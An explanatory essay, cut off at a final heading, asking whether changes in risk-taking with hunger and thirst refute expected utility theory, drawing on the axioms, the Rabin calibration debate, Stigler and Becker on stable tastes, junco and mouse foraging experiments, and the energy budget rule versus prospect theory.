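# Do changes in risk-taking with hunger and thirst refute expected utility theory?

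## What expected utility theory says, and where stable preferences come in

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics of how a consistent chooser ranks options whose results depend on chance. Economists, and the psychologists and biologists who borrowed the theory, usually assume when applying it that each chooser has a fixed attitude to risk. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, cite experiments that challenge this assumption, in which hunger or thirst changed the risks that mice and people took.

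A thirsty monkey and a sated one can choose differently between the same two gambles. Does this difference refute expected utility theory, or only its users' added assumption that preferences are stable?

### Lotteries and the four axioms

The modern form of expected utility theory comes from a 1944 book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It is about choices between lotteries. *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, an online teaching page from EconPort, defines a lottery as a probability distribution over a known, finite set of outcomes, which can be sums of money, goods or events. A coin toss that gives a monkey 0.5 ml of juice on heads and nothing on tails is a lottery. A sure 0.18 ml is also a lottery, with all the probability on a single outcome.

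Lotteries can also be prizes in other lotteries. Airiau and Grandi's lecture slides, *Uncertainty & Decision*, define a mixture of lotteries A and B as the prospect of getting A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Multiplying the probabilities through turns the mixture into an ordinary lottery over the final prizes.

Textbooks now usually state von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions as four axioms about a chooser's preferences over lotteries:

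- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C with enough A in it is better than B, and some mixture with little enough A in it is worse than B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

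Independence is the most distinctive of these axioms. Suppose the monkey prefers the sure 0.18 ml to the coin toss for 0.5 ml, and an experimenter then adds to both options a 50% chance that the trial gives nothing. The monkey now chooses between a 50% chance of 0.18 ml and a 25% chance of 0.5 ml, and the axiom requires it to keep preferring the smaller amount. As Cox and Sadiraj (2006) point out in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, this axiom gives the theory its defining feature, a formula linear in the probabilities.

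Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser who satisfies their conditions ranks lotteries as if by attaching a number u(x) to each outcome x and averaging. For a lottery L that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the chooser prefers whichever lottery has the higher value. The function u is the utility function. Its numbers come out of the choices. Set u(0) = 0 and u(0.5) = 1, then offer the monkey a sure 0.18 ml against a lottery that pays 0.5 ml with probability p and otherwise nothing, and raise p until the monkey is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, then u(0.18) = 0.6.

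That one number is enough to predict new choices. Suppose the monkey chooses between a 70% chance of 0.18 ml and a 40% chance of 0.5 ml. The expected utilities are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so the monkey should take the 70% chance, even though it yields only 0.126 ml on average and the alternative yields 0.2 ml. This follows from the independence axiom, which lets us replace the 0.18 ml with the lottery that the monkey finds exactly as good, a 60% chance of 0.5 ml. The 70% chance of 0.18 ml then becomes a 42% chance of 0.5 ml, which is better than a 40% chance of 0.5 ml.

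Choices between lotteries determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying every utility by ten and adding three leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. An experimenter who fits one function to a thirsty monkey's choices between juice gambles, and another to a sated monkey's, can therefore compare the shapes of the two functions, but cannot tell from those choices alone whether a drop of juice is worth more to the thirsty animal.

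### Curvature and certainty equivalents

The shape of the utility function determines the chooser's attitude to risk. A function is concave when, for any amounts a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

u(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≥ λu(a) + (1 − λ)u(b).

The left side is the utility of receiving the average amount for certain. The right side is the expected utility of a gamble that gives a with probability λ and b otherwise. A chooser with a concave function, for whom each extra drop adds less utility than the one before, therefore never prefers the gamble to its average and is called risk averse. The general result is known as Jensen's inequality. A convex function, which gets steeper as the amount grows, makes the chooser risk seeking, and a straight line makes the chooser risk neutral.

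Caring about variability therefore does not violate expected utility theory. Houston and Rosenström list several authors who call animals' responses to variable food irrational or suboptimal, and reply that an animal that responds this way may well be maximising expected utility.

The certainty equivalent measures this attitude to risk. It is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the lottery, so its utility equals the lottery's expected utility. For example, the concave function u(x) = √(2x) fits the numbers above, since it gives 0.6 for 0.18 ml and 1 for 0.5 ml. With this function, the coin toss for 0.5 ml has an expected utility of 0.5. The certainty equivalent c solves √(2c) = 0.5, so c = 0.125 ml, half of the 0.25 ml that the toss yields on average. The risk premium is the average minus the certainty equivalent, and it is positive for a risk-averse chooser. With the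 convex function u(x) = 4x², the same toss has a certainty equivalent of about 0.35 ml, so the premium is negative.

Experimenters usually infer the utility function from certainty equivalents, which they can observe without knowing the function. Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, had two macaques choose between a gamble and a safe amount of blackcurrant juice, which varied from 0 to 0.5 ml in steps of 0.05 ml. A gamble's certainty equivalent was the safe amount that an animal would choose half the time. The researchers assigned a utility of one half to the certainty equivalent of an even-odds gamble between nothing and 0.5 ml. They then used that amount as a prize in two further gambles, whose certainty equivalents had utilities of one quarter and three quarters. A third round identified the amounts with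 utilities of one eighth and seven eighths.

Both monkeys' utility curves were convex for small rewards and concave for large ones, so each monkey was risk seeking over small rewards and risk averse over larger ones. A single fixed utility function can therefore produce both attitudes, and a shift from one to the other as rewards grow is not evidence that an animal's preferences have changed.

In expected utility theory, attitudes to risk come only from the curvature of the utility function. Prospect theory, a rival account that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, adds other sources, including distorted probability weights, so that a chooser may treat a 50% chance as though it were 42%. Hunger could in principle change either the curvature or the weights. If it changes the curvature, choices still satisfy the axioms within each condition. If it distorts the weights, choices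 will in general violate the independence axiom, and experimenters have to test for that separately, as some have done with starlings and monkeys.

### What counts as an outcome

The four axioms concern one set of preferences held at one time, and none of them links a chooser's preferences on Monday to its preferences on Tuesday. Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept questions of timing out of their theory by placing all outcomes at a single moment.

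Suppose, for illustration, that a monkey's choices fit u(x) = √(2x) on Monday and u(x) = 4x² on Tuesday, after a change in how much water it has had. The coin toss for 0.5 ml is worth as much to it as a certain 0.125 ml on Monday and about 0.35 ml on Tuesday. Offered the toss or 0.2 ml for certain, it therefore takes the sure drink on Monday and the toss on Tuesday. Its choices obey every axiom on each day, but someone who pooled the two days would see it choose each option over the other and might conclude that its choices are inconsistent.

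The axioms also leave open what the outcomes are, and Cox and Sadiraj build their paper on this point. They use "expected utility theory" for all models that rest on a set of axioms including independence, and they count each definition of the prizes as a different model. They consider three models, in which utility depends on terminal wealth (everything the chooser owns after the lottery pays out), on income (the amount gained or lost), or on initial wealth and income as separate variables.

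They were responding to an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin, which he and Richard Thaler presented in 2001 as showing that expected utility theory is implausible. The argument concerns a person who, at every level of wealth above 100, would turn down an even-odds gamble to lose 100 or gain 110. If utility is a concave function of terminal wealth, this person's marginal utility (the extra utility from one more unit of money) must fall to at most 10/11 of its former value over every stretch of 210. No gain, however large, can then add more than 11 × 210 = 2,310 times the marginal utility at the person's present wealth, while a loss of 1,680 reduces utility by at least about 2,400 times that amount. So the person must refuse an even-odds gamble to lose 1,680 or win a billion, which is absurd.

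Cox and Sadiraj accept the derivation but reject the conclusion about the theory. In their example, utility depends on income instead of final wealth, with u(y) = y^0.9 for gains of 1 or more and a straight line below that. This person also refuses to risk 100 for 110, because the gain would have to be about 149, but accepts a 1,680 loss against a gain of 3,412. The model obeys the axioms and avoids the absurd result. However, it doesn't allow wealth to affect risk-taking, so Cox and Sadiraj also offer a model in which utility depends on both initial wealth and income. In that model, a person's attitude to risk may change with initial wealth, and refusing small gambles still has no absurd consequences.

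Hunger fits easily into that last model. If we replace initial wealth with the chooser's bodily state (hunger, thirst, energy reserves or hormone levels at the time of choosing) and income with food or juice, the theory allows a different utility curve for each level of hunger. Economists call such a utility function state-dependent.

Decision theory also uses the word "state" for a state of nature, which is one of the ways the world may turn out, such as a coin landing heads. The state of nature determines what a lottery pays. A bodily state, such as hunger, is a condition the chooser is already in when making the choice, and it affects how much the payment is worth.

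The decision theorist Peter Wakker thinks Cox and Sadiraj use the name "expected utility" too broadly. Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, reserves it for preferences that depend only on final wealth. On that definition, a person's choices must stay the same if a sum is added to their initial wealth and subtracted from every prize. Wakker argues that economists can harmlessly leave a constant initial wealth out of the notation, since this merely rescales the outcomes. But utility of income amounts to letting the reference point, the level from which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses, vary from one choice to the next. Wakker calls this a "fundamental breakaway" that belongs to prospect theory.

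This disagreement is partly about terminology, and Cox and Sadiraj are right about the axioms as written, since none of them mentions wealth. Wakker's worry is justified when the reference point depends on how a question is worded, because a person may then reverse their ranking of two final positions when only the description changes. Hunger and thirst, unlike wording, change the final position itself. A thirsty monkey and a sated monkey that each drink 0.5 ml end up in different physical conditions, so even someone who insists on final positions has no reason to expect the same choices from both.

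The strict reading usually predicts a shift. Suppose utility is √(2w), where w is the water the animal already has in reserve plus whatever the lottery adds. With nothing in reserve, the toss for 0.5 ml is worth a sure 0.125 ml, as before. With 1 ml in reserve, the same toss is worth about 0.237 ml. If the alternative is a sure 0.2 ml, the animal takes the sure amount when it has no reserve and gambles when it has 1 ml, even though its utility function is the same. Among smooth functions, only straight lines and exponentials never predict such a shift. For an exponential function, a larger reserve multiplies every utility by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged.

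### Why economists assume stable tastes

Economists adopted the assumption of stable preferences for methodological reasons. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, Becker (1976) names the core assumptions of that approach as maximising behaviour, markets that tend to equilibrium, and stable preferences. Becker writes that economists assume preferences change little over time and differ little between rich and poor or between cultures, partly because economists have had little to contribute on how preferences form.

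The stronger reason to assume stable preferences is that an analyst who can invoke a change in taste whenever a prediction fails can explain any behaviour after the fact without being able to predict it. Becker's example is the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who applied a calculus of pleasure and pain to all human conduct but, in Becker's judgement, often ended up with tautologies because he did not assume stable preferences.

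Stigler and Becker (1977) go further in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They argue that people don't dispute tastes for the same reason they don't dispute the Rocky Mountains, which are there from year to year and are the same for everyone. They acknowledge that nobody can directly prove that tastes are this stable and alike. They ask readers to judge the claim by whether economists who keep looking for differences in prices and incomes explain more than economists who stop at a difference in taste.

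Stigler and Becker's method is clearest in cases that seem to contradict stable tastes. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a person hears, the stronger the taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker keep the taste constant. The listener's utility depends on music appreciation, which the listener produces from time and "music capital", the skill built up by earlier listening. As listening adds to this capital, each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, so the person consumes more of it with the same utility function.

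Heroin has the opposite effect. Past use depletes the stock, so each dose yields less euphoria. A user whose demand for euphoria barely responds to its cost therefore takes more heroin but gets less euphoria.

Tastes can be fixed in this sense while behaviour changes a good deal. Becker says the stable preferences are for underlying aims such as health, prestige or sensual pleasure, which people produce from the things they buy, and not for goods such as oranges or cars. Hunger can be treated the same way, with the body's reserves in place of music capital. A person may take more risks over food when hungry because a meal does more for an unchanging aim. A shift in gambling with hunger can therefore be consistent with Stigler and Becker's view, though it is a problem for anyone who took their slogan to mean that a person's utility curve for grams of food or millilitres of juice stays fixed.

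### Four claims

Writers who call hunger a problem for expected utility theory may have any of four claims in mind, and different observations bear on each.

| | Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choices made in one bodily state obey the axioms. | At one level of thirst, a preference reverses when the experimenter mixes both options with the same third lottery. |
| 2 | One fixed utility function of the amount gained holds in all bodily states. | The certainty equivalent of the same juice gamble changes with thirst. |
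| 3 | One fixed utility function of total holdings holds in all bodily states. | Thirsty and sated choices refuse to fit one curve, even after the experimenter adds the body's water to the juice. |
| 4 | Preferences do not change over time. | The chooser ranks the same outcomes, in full description, differently on two occasions. |

Expected utility theory itself claims only that choices made in one bodily state obey the axioms. The other three claims are assumptions of stability, and someone can give up any of them and keep the axioms. Whether the effects of hunger and thirst count against the claim that preferences don't change depends on what a full description of an outcome includes. If it leaves out thirst, every reversal caused by thirst counts against the claim, but if it includes thirst, only a reversal between two occasions of equal thirst does.

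Becker's worry is serious here because, without any stability, the axioms forbid almost nothing. Any single choice between two different lotteries fits some utility function. It takes at least two choices to reveal a violation of independence, and if the chooser's utility function may have changed between them, those choices can't establish a violation. Even a test of the axioms alone therefore assumes that preferences stay stable during the test. Bujold and colleagues averaged 423 trials a session with one monkey and 338 with the other, and the animals drank juice throughout. To limit the effect of satiety, they stopped for the day when performance fell sharply, and they alternated the order of the two kinds of choice they wanted to compare.

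The test needs preferences to be stable only within a bodily state, not across states. A bodily state is much harder to use to explain away awkward choices than a change of taste, provided that the experimenter fixes it in advance, for instance by withholding water for a set number of hours, and does not infer it from the choices it is supposed to explain. The utility curve fitted to one set of choices made while thirsty must then predict other choices made while thirsty. Against critics who say that utility functions merely redescribe data, Houston and Rosenström make the general point that researchers have fitted such functions to honeybees and monkeys and used them to predict choices in new contexts.

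Another argument for stable preferences concerns rationality more than prediction. A chooser whose ranking flips with thirst could hold a ticket for the sure drink, pay a small fee to exchange it for the gamble when its thirst changes, and pay again to change back, ending with the original ticket and less money. Economists call such a cycle a money pump. Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge that their model with the pair, like the income model and prospect theory, does not rule out every anomaly of this general sort. This money pump requires tickets that stay unredeemed while the chooser's thirst changes. Bujold and colleagues' monkeys received their juice at the end of each trial, so they had nothing to trade back.

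## Juncos that gamble for food when they are short of energy

Juncos are small North American sparrows that eat seeds. In winter they must find enough food each day to survive the night, when they cannot feed. In 1980 the biologists Caraco, Martindale and Whittam published *An empirical demonstration of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, the first direct test of whether a bird's attitude to risk depends on how well it is meeting that need.

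### Seeds for certain, or a chance of more

Yellow-eyed juncos (*Junco phaeonotus*) in an aviary chose between two feeding stations. One always gave the same number of millet seeds, and the other gave a number that varied from visit to visit. The researchers used certainty equivalents to turn each bird's choices into a utility function, as Bujold and colleagues later did with monkeys. For example, a bird that valued two certain seeds as much as an even chance of nothing or six would have a concave utility function, and a bird that needed four certain seeds to match the same gamble would have a convex one.

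The juncos were risk averse, with concave curves, when the food they could expect over the day more than covered the energy they used in 24 hours (a positive energy budget). When the budget was negative, the same birds were risk seeking and their curves were convex.

A follow-up with four birds of a related species, Caraco's (1981) *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, shows how the researchers set these budgets. At 10°C, with ten hours of light, a 19-gram junco ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant, 163 of them in the first 90 minutes. Caraco removed the food after those 90 minutes, leaving the bird 8.5 hours to get the other 602 seeds. After one hour without food, a bird that received 120 seeds an hour could expect 900 by nightfall, well above the 602 it needed. After four hours without food and at 60 seeds an hour,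 it could expect only 270. Two hours without food and 90 seeds an hour gave 585, which Caraco called a balanced budget.

In each experiment, one station gave a constant number of seeds, and the other gave one of two numbers with equal chance, averaging the same as the constant reward. The bird first made 24 visits with only one station stocked on each visit, which taught it what each station offered. It then made 25 free choices, and Caraco counted a preference if it chose the same station at least 18 times.

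| Energy budget | Experiments | Constant reward preferred | No clear preference | Variable reward preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Bird C chose between a certain four seeds and an even chance of one or seven. It took the certain four in 22 of 25 choices on a positive energy budget, in none on a negative budget, and in 18 of 25 on a balanced budget. Caraco tested the bird in that order. Its preference for the certain option partly returned when food became easier to get, so a steady drift in its tastes over the weeks cannot explain the results.

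On a positive energy budget, this bird's choices require u(4) to be greater than the average of u(1) and u(7), and on a negative budget they require it to be smaller. No single utility function of the seeds gained can therefore fit its choices in both bodily states. This does not contradict the axioms of expected utility theory, because the bird made the two sets of choices in different states.

In nearly every experiment, the birds made a few visits to the station they liked less. Caraco suspected that they were sampling, since food sources in nature change and a forager gains from checking on them. But the data could not rule out that the birds instead divided their visits to reach a preferred overall level of risk. This would also fit expected utility theory, because seeds add up over a session, and a bird may do best with a total that varies a little but not a lot.

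### Replacing scarcity with cold

These experiments had a flaw, which Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) describe in *Risky Theories*, their review of 59 studies of animals choosing between steady and variable food. To keep the birds on the intended budget, the researchers made the wait after each meal proportional to its size, so the variable station offered variable waits as well as variable meals. At 120 seeds an hour, the birds waited about half a minute after a one-seed meal and three and a half minutes after a seven-seed meal. At 60 seeds an hour, the waits were twice as long.

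This matters because Kacelnik and Bateson found that animals were usually risk averse when choosing between steady and variable amounts, but almost always preferred the variable option when choosing between steady and variable delays. If long waits strengthen that preference, a junco on a poor budget might choose the variable station because its waits vary, regardless of the bird's energy reserves. The waits in the early junco experiments came after the meal, though, and such delays should influence choice less than delays between a choice and its reward. The flaw weakens the evidence from these experiments but does not provide a worked-out alternative explanation.

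Caraco and five colleagues removed the flaw in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the food supply. A small bird uses more energy to keep warm in the cold, so the same seeds at the same intervals can more than cover its needs on a mild day and fall short on a cold one. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a station that always gave four seeds and one that gave either one or seven with equal probability. At 19°C they preferred the constant station. At 1°C they preferred the variable one, though not uniformly, since Kacelnik and Bateson's table records the cold birds as risk seeking or without a preference. The waiting times were the same at both temperatures, so they cannot account for the shift.

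### Deriving the energy budget rule

In 1981 the biologist David Stephens showed why a small bird in winter might do well to behave like this. Houston, Fawcett and colleagues (2014) describe the model in *Clarifying the relationship between prospect theory and risk-sensitive foraging theory*. A bird has energy reserves x₀ and time t left until dusk. It can feed from either of two sources with the same average gain g per unit of time but different variability. It survives the night only if its reserves at dusk exceed a critical level k.

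Whichever source the bird uses, its expected reserves at dusk are m = x₀ + gt. The actual figure varies around m, and since it adds up many separate finds, Stephens could treat it as normally distributed with some standard deviation σ, which is larger for the more variable source. The probability that a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation σ exceeds k is

P(survival) = Φ((m − k)/σ),

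where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Since Φ rises with z, the bird should choose the source that makes (m − k)/σ larger.

If m is greater than k, the fraction is positive and a smaller σ makes it larger, so the steady source is better. If m is less than k, the fraction is negative and a larger σ brings it closer to zero, so the variable source is better. If m equals k, both sources give a survival probability of one half. This is the energy budget rule, under which an animal should avoid variable food when its expected intake is enough to survive and prefer it when it is not.

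Suppose a bird needs 100 units of energy by dusk, and the totals from the two sources have standard deviations of 5 and 20.

| Expected total at dusk | Survival with the steady source (σ = 5) | Survival with the variable source (σ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 90 | 2.3% | 30.9% |

If the bird expects a total of 110, that is two standard deviations above the threshold with the steady source but only half a standard deviation above it with the variable source. If it expects 90, the total is two standard deviations below the threshold with the steady source and half a standard deviation below it with the variable one. A hungry bird should even accept a lower average in return for more variability. If the variable source averaged only 85, the bird would still survive 22.7% of the time, about ten times as often as with the steady source averaging 90.

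Stephens assumed that the bird picks one source and stays with it until dusk. Houston and McNamara later showed that the rule still holds if the bird can switch between sources, and also if it can starve during the day, except when its reserves are very low.

In the version with repeated choices, if a bird on a negative budget tries the variable source and has bad luck, its expected total falls further below what it needs, so it has no reason to go back to the steady source. Houston and Rosenström point out that the rule never predicts that a forager leaves the variable option after a loss, yet rats, monkeys and people often do. Tests in other species have had mixed results, and Houston and Rosenström regard the evidence as a bigger problem for the rule than any theoretical objection.

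### One utility function, two attitudes to risk

Maximising the chance of survival is one way of maximising expected utility. Let the utility of reserves x at dusk be 1 if x is above 100 and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a food source is then the probability of ending above 100, which is the probability of survival. The bird in the table maximises this probability in both rows, with the same utility function, even though its attitude to risk reverses.

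The step function also produces concave and convex curves like those of the real juncos. A bird choosing a meal in the middle of the day does not know how much more food it will find. Suppose that amount has a standard deviation of 20 units, and the bird can choose between a certain 10 units and an even chance of 0 or 20. If it expects to have 100 units at dusk without this meal, the certain 10 units give it a 69.1% chance of survival, and the gamble gives it 67.1%. If it expects only 80, the certain meal gives it 30.9% and the gamble 32.9%.

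The certainty equivalent of the same gamble is therefore about 8.8 units for the better-fed bird and 11.2 for the hungrier one. An experimenter who recorded only meal sizes would draw a concave curve for the better-fed bird and a convex curve for the hungrier one. Plotted against expected reserves, both are parts of one S-shaped curve, which is convex below the threshold and concave above it. Houston and Rosenström make the general point that, under the rule, the value of energy is a step function only at dusk and a smooth S-shaped function at any earlier time.

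The same function can also cover the experiment with temperature if we measure the bird's holdings at dawn rather than at dusk. Suppose that a bird expects to have 100 units at dusk, and that a mild night uses up 90 units and a cold night 110. If utility is a function of reserves at dusk, its step is at 90 on mild nights and at 110 on cold ones, so the function changes with the weather. If it is a function of reserves at dawn, the step is always at zero. The bird expects to have 10 units to spare after a mild night and to be 10 short after a cold one, and the percentages in the table apply again. So for one function of total holdings to explain an animal's choices, the holdings must take into account what the animal will use up as well as what it will take in.

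The biological account also partly answers Becker's worry about explanations invented after the fact, because it starts from reproductive value, an animal's expected contribution of offspring to later generations, instead of inferring utility from choices. Natural selection tends to favour choices that maximise reproductive value, and an observer can in principle measure it without watching the animal choose. Caraco (1980), in *On habitat selection in a multiattribute stochastic environment*, notes that the function in such models can represent a utility function or a number of descendants, and takes it to represent Darwinian fitness. Houston and Rosenström stress that an explanation in terms of reproductive value is also an explanation in terms of utility, but a utility function that fits an animal's choices need not make evolutionary sense.

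Reproductive value is hard to measure. Mayack and Naug (2011) tried to build a utility function for honeybees by recording the proportion that survived 6 or 24 hours of starvation after meals of different sizes. Houston and Rosenström object that survival is only part of reproductive value, since the growth of the colony matters too, and that the value of a given reserve depends on the environment. In the dark-eyed junco study, Caraco measured how many seeds a bird needs in a day, and the model uses this number to predict where the bird's attitude to risk should change, but it assumes the step in reproductive value at that point.

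### When survival is not the only aim

The step function also assumes that an animal gains nothing from reserves beyond those it needs for one night. If it must survive several days, extra energy at dusk has value because starting the next morning with very low reserves is dangerous. Reserves can also be too large, because a fat bird may be easier for a predator to catch. Houston and colleagues calculated the best policy over several days and found that both effects change the shape of the value function, and therefore the reserves at which gambling is the better choice.

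An animal with enough energy to survive can still prefer risk if more energy would let it breed. Houston and Rosenström describe an animal that needs one level of energy to survive and a higher level to breed as well. Suppose that the thresholds are 100 and 110, that survival alone has a value of 5, and that survival with breeding has a value of 7. A sure 105 is then worth 5. An even chance of 100 or 110 is worth 6, because the animal always survives and breeds half the time. An even chance of 90 or 120 is worth only 3.5, because the animal dies half the time. The animal therefore does best with an intermediate amount of variability. The biologist Hurly proposed this model in 2003 to explain why rufous hummingbirds had preferred intermediate variability.

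McNamara, Merad and Houston showed in 1991 that adding a constant risk of predation or disease to every option leaves the best policy unchanged if starvation is the only danger that depends on the animal's choices. But if the animal also breeds once its reserves reach some level, the same constant risk can make gambling worthwhile even when the average gain is positive.

A rough calculation shows why. Let V(x) be the expected number of offspring of an animal with reserves x. In each short period it gains g on average, with variance s², and dies from some cause other than starvation with probability d. Its value now equals its average value at the end of the period, reduced by the chance that it dies first. For small gains and a small d, this gives approximately

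½s²V″(x) = dV(x) − gV′(x),

where V′ is the slope of the value function and V″ is its curvature, negative where the animal is risk averse and positive where it is risk seeking.

When d is zero and food is plentiful enough for g to be positive, the right-hand side is always negative, so the animal avoids risk at every level of reserves. With some risk of predation, its attitude to risk depends on how close it is to breeding. Near starvation, the animal has little value to lose to a predator, so the gV′ term dominates and the animal is risk averse. With large reserves, it has a lot to lose by waiting, so dV can exceed gV′ and the animal may favor a gamble that might let it breed sooner. A later paper, *Optimal foraging of a reproducing animal as a discounted reward problem* (published online in 2016), studies this case with equal mortality under all options and also finds that the value function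 is concave at low reserves.

In this model hunger makes an animal more cautious, the opposite of what the energy budget rule predicts, and the value function again stays the same. So a biologist cannot predict from hunger alone whether an animal should take more risks. The prediction also depends on whether the animal is trying to survive a night or to reach breeding condition, and on what else might kill it. Unless the researcher settles these points before the experiment, one model or another can fit a shift in either direction, so the shift is weak evidence for any of them.

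### Does the rule justify prospect theory?

Prospect theory's value function resembles the S-shaped survival curve. It is concave for gains and convex for losses, both measured from a reference point that is usually the chooser's present position. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, most people preferred a sure gain of $240 to a one-in-four chance of $1,000, but chose to gamble rather than accept a sure loss of $750.

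McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov (2008), in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences*, argue that natural selection could have produced this pattern. In their model, an individual needs a minimum amount of food to survive, receives an uncertain amount from the environment, and chooses between a certain extra payoff and a gamble with the same average. Gambling gives it a better chance of survival when the environment provides less than the minimum on average, and the certain payoff is better when the environment provides more. Where conditions vary, selection therefore favours individuals who gamble in hard times and take the certain payoff in good times, whom McDermott and colleagues call prospectors.

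They treat the survival threshold as prospect theory's reference point, so expecting to fall short of it counts as being in the domain of losses. They suggest that people still tend to gamble when they expect to fall short, even in decisions that have little to do with foraging, which may be why voters seem more willing to take risks when things are going badly.

The model of McDermott and colleagues is an application of expected utility theory, because its individuals maximise their probability of survival and the survival curve is their utility function. McDermott and colleagues present their result as a departure from standard economic theory, which they describe as always favouring the option with the highest expected payoff, but expected utility theory does not require this. The model alone therefore does not support prospect theory over expected utility theory.

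Houston and colleagues reply that the energy budget rule and prospect theory differ in their reference points. In prospect theory, gains and losses are changes from an earlier position, so how someone reached a position matters. In the energy budget rule, only the final level of reserves matters. Suppose two birds need 100 units by dusk and both now expect 110. One expected 130 this morning and has had bad luck, while the other expected 90 and has had good luck. Under the rule, both should choose the steady source. If the reference point is what each bird expected in the morning, prospect theory treats the first bird as having lost and the second as having gained, so it allows them to choose differently.

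The survival curve could reproduce prospect theory's pattern consistently only if the point where it changes from convex to concave moved with the animal's current reserves, and the survival threshold does not move with them. A well-fed bird facing a small loss would still be on the concave part of the curve and should avoid risk, whereas prospect theory predicts that it will gamble.

These models do not produce loss aversion either. The curve that McDermott and colleagues use is symmetrical about the threshold, so a small loss there matters exactly as much as a small gain. If the bird can choose between Stephens's two sources, a small gain there matters more than an equal loss, which is the opposite of loss aversion. With the standard deviations of 5 and 20 used above, a bird that expects exactly 100 units has a 50% chance of survival with either source. If it gains 5 units, it can use the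 steady source and survive with a probability of 84.1%. If it loses 5 units, it should use the variable source, which gives it a 40.1% chance. The gain adds 34 percentage points and the loss removes only 10.

Houston and colleagues conclude that the energy budget rule gives no rational justification for the reference point. They are right, because a theory in which only final reserves count cannot explain why it should matter how an animal reached them. But this does not show that real birds ignore their past. In Caraco's experiments with dark-eyed juncos, every bird tested on a negative energy budget had earlier had a better one, so it was both short of energy and worse off than before. The energy budget rule and the reference-point account both predict that such a bird will gamble. One of Caraco's reviewers suggested that animals living where food is always scarce might respond differently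 from juncos that suddenly face a shortage. Caraco agreed that animals in constant scarcity might survive better by using less energy and staying cautious.

A different model may still connect evolution with the choices that prospect theory describes. People tend to avoid risk when gains are likely or losses unlikely, and to seek it when gains are unlikely or losses likely. Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues (2015) show in *Risk attitudes in a changing environment* that this fourfold pattern can be adaptive when good and bad conditions tend to persist. An animal's current options are then evidence about the food it will find later, so they affect the value of its reserves.

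## Mice that gamble less when deprived, and the wider animal record

The energy budget rule predicts that an animal short of food will gamble for it. Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011) report in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* that their mice instead became more cautious when deprived of food or water.

### Two levers with the same average

Each trial began when a light came on and two levers slid into the chamber. The safe lever always gave the mouse 0.01 ml of sugar water. The risky lever had four versions: a guaranteed 0.01 ml, a 50% chance of 0.02 ml, a 25% chance of 0.04 ml and a 12.5% chance of 0.08 ml. All four average 0.01 ml, so the levers differed only in how much the payoff varied. After each press both levers retracted for ten seconds, and each session lasted an hour.

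Six mice worked for plain sugar water. While they had free access to food and water, they pressed both levers about equally, whatever the level of risk. The researchers then limited them to one hour of water a day, and later restricted their food instead, which kept them at about 85% of their normal weight. Under both restrictions, the mice preferred the safe lever to the 12.5% chance of 0.08 ml. When the researchers swapped the levers, the mice moved most of their presses to the new safe side.

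Every mouse went through the conditions in the same order and never returned to free feeding, so practice might explain the change, but the pattern within sessions suggests it does not. Thirsty mice began by choosing the safe lever almost exclusively, then gradually lost the preference as they drank, and had none after about 40 minutes, whereas an effect of practice would not wear off within the hour. Their rate of pressing the risky lever hardly changed, so almost all of the effect came from extra presses on the safe one.

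If we set u(0) = 0, indifference between the levers means that u(0.08) is eight times u(0.01). The deprived mice's choices imply that it is less than that. No single utility function of the amount drunk can fit both. A single function of the body's total reserves can, if it bends sharply when reserves are low and straightens as they fill, as a square-root function does.

A utility function that depends only on the amount drunk could still fit the mouse results. A mouse with plenty of food and water at home has little reason to care which lever it presses, and may press almost at random. Suppose a mouse takes the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βc)), where c is the difference in expected utility and β is how strongly that difference affects its choices. If the safe lever is better by 0.1, the mouse takes it 52% of the time when β is 1, and 88% of the time when β is 20. Raising β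 has the same effect as multiplying every utility by the same number, so thirst could turn apparent indifference into strong caution without changing the shape of the utility curve. But a higher β could not turn a preference for the safe option into a preference for the risky one, as happened with the juncos.

Leblond and colleagues attribute the shift to demand, meaning how much of the reward the animal wants overall. Five other mice, whose sugar water contained 20% alcohol, stayed indifferent to risk even when deprived. They were indifferent from the start of each session, before they had drunk much, so intoxication was not the cause. Mice can tolerate only so much alcohol, which limits their demand. Another six mice pressed the safe lever more often the less alcohol the solution contained.

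On this account, a mouse with high demand cannot tolerate long gaps between rewards. The riskiest lever has a 7% chance of giving no reward in 20 presses, which take more than three minutes. Leblond and colleagues compare the mouse to someone bailing out a boat. If the leak is slow, frequent cupfuls and occasional bucketfuls work equally well, but if water is pouring in, the person cannot wait for the bucket. They concede that this is hardly a genuine model yet.

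### Were the mice heading for starvation?

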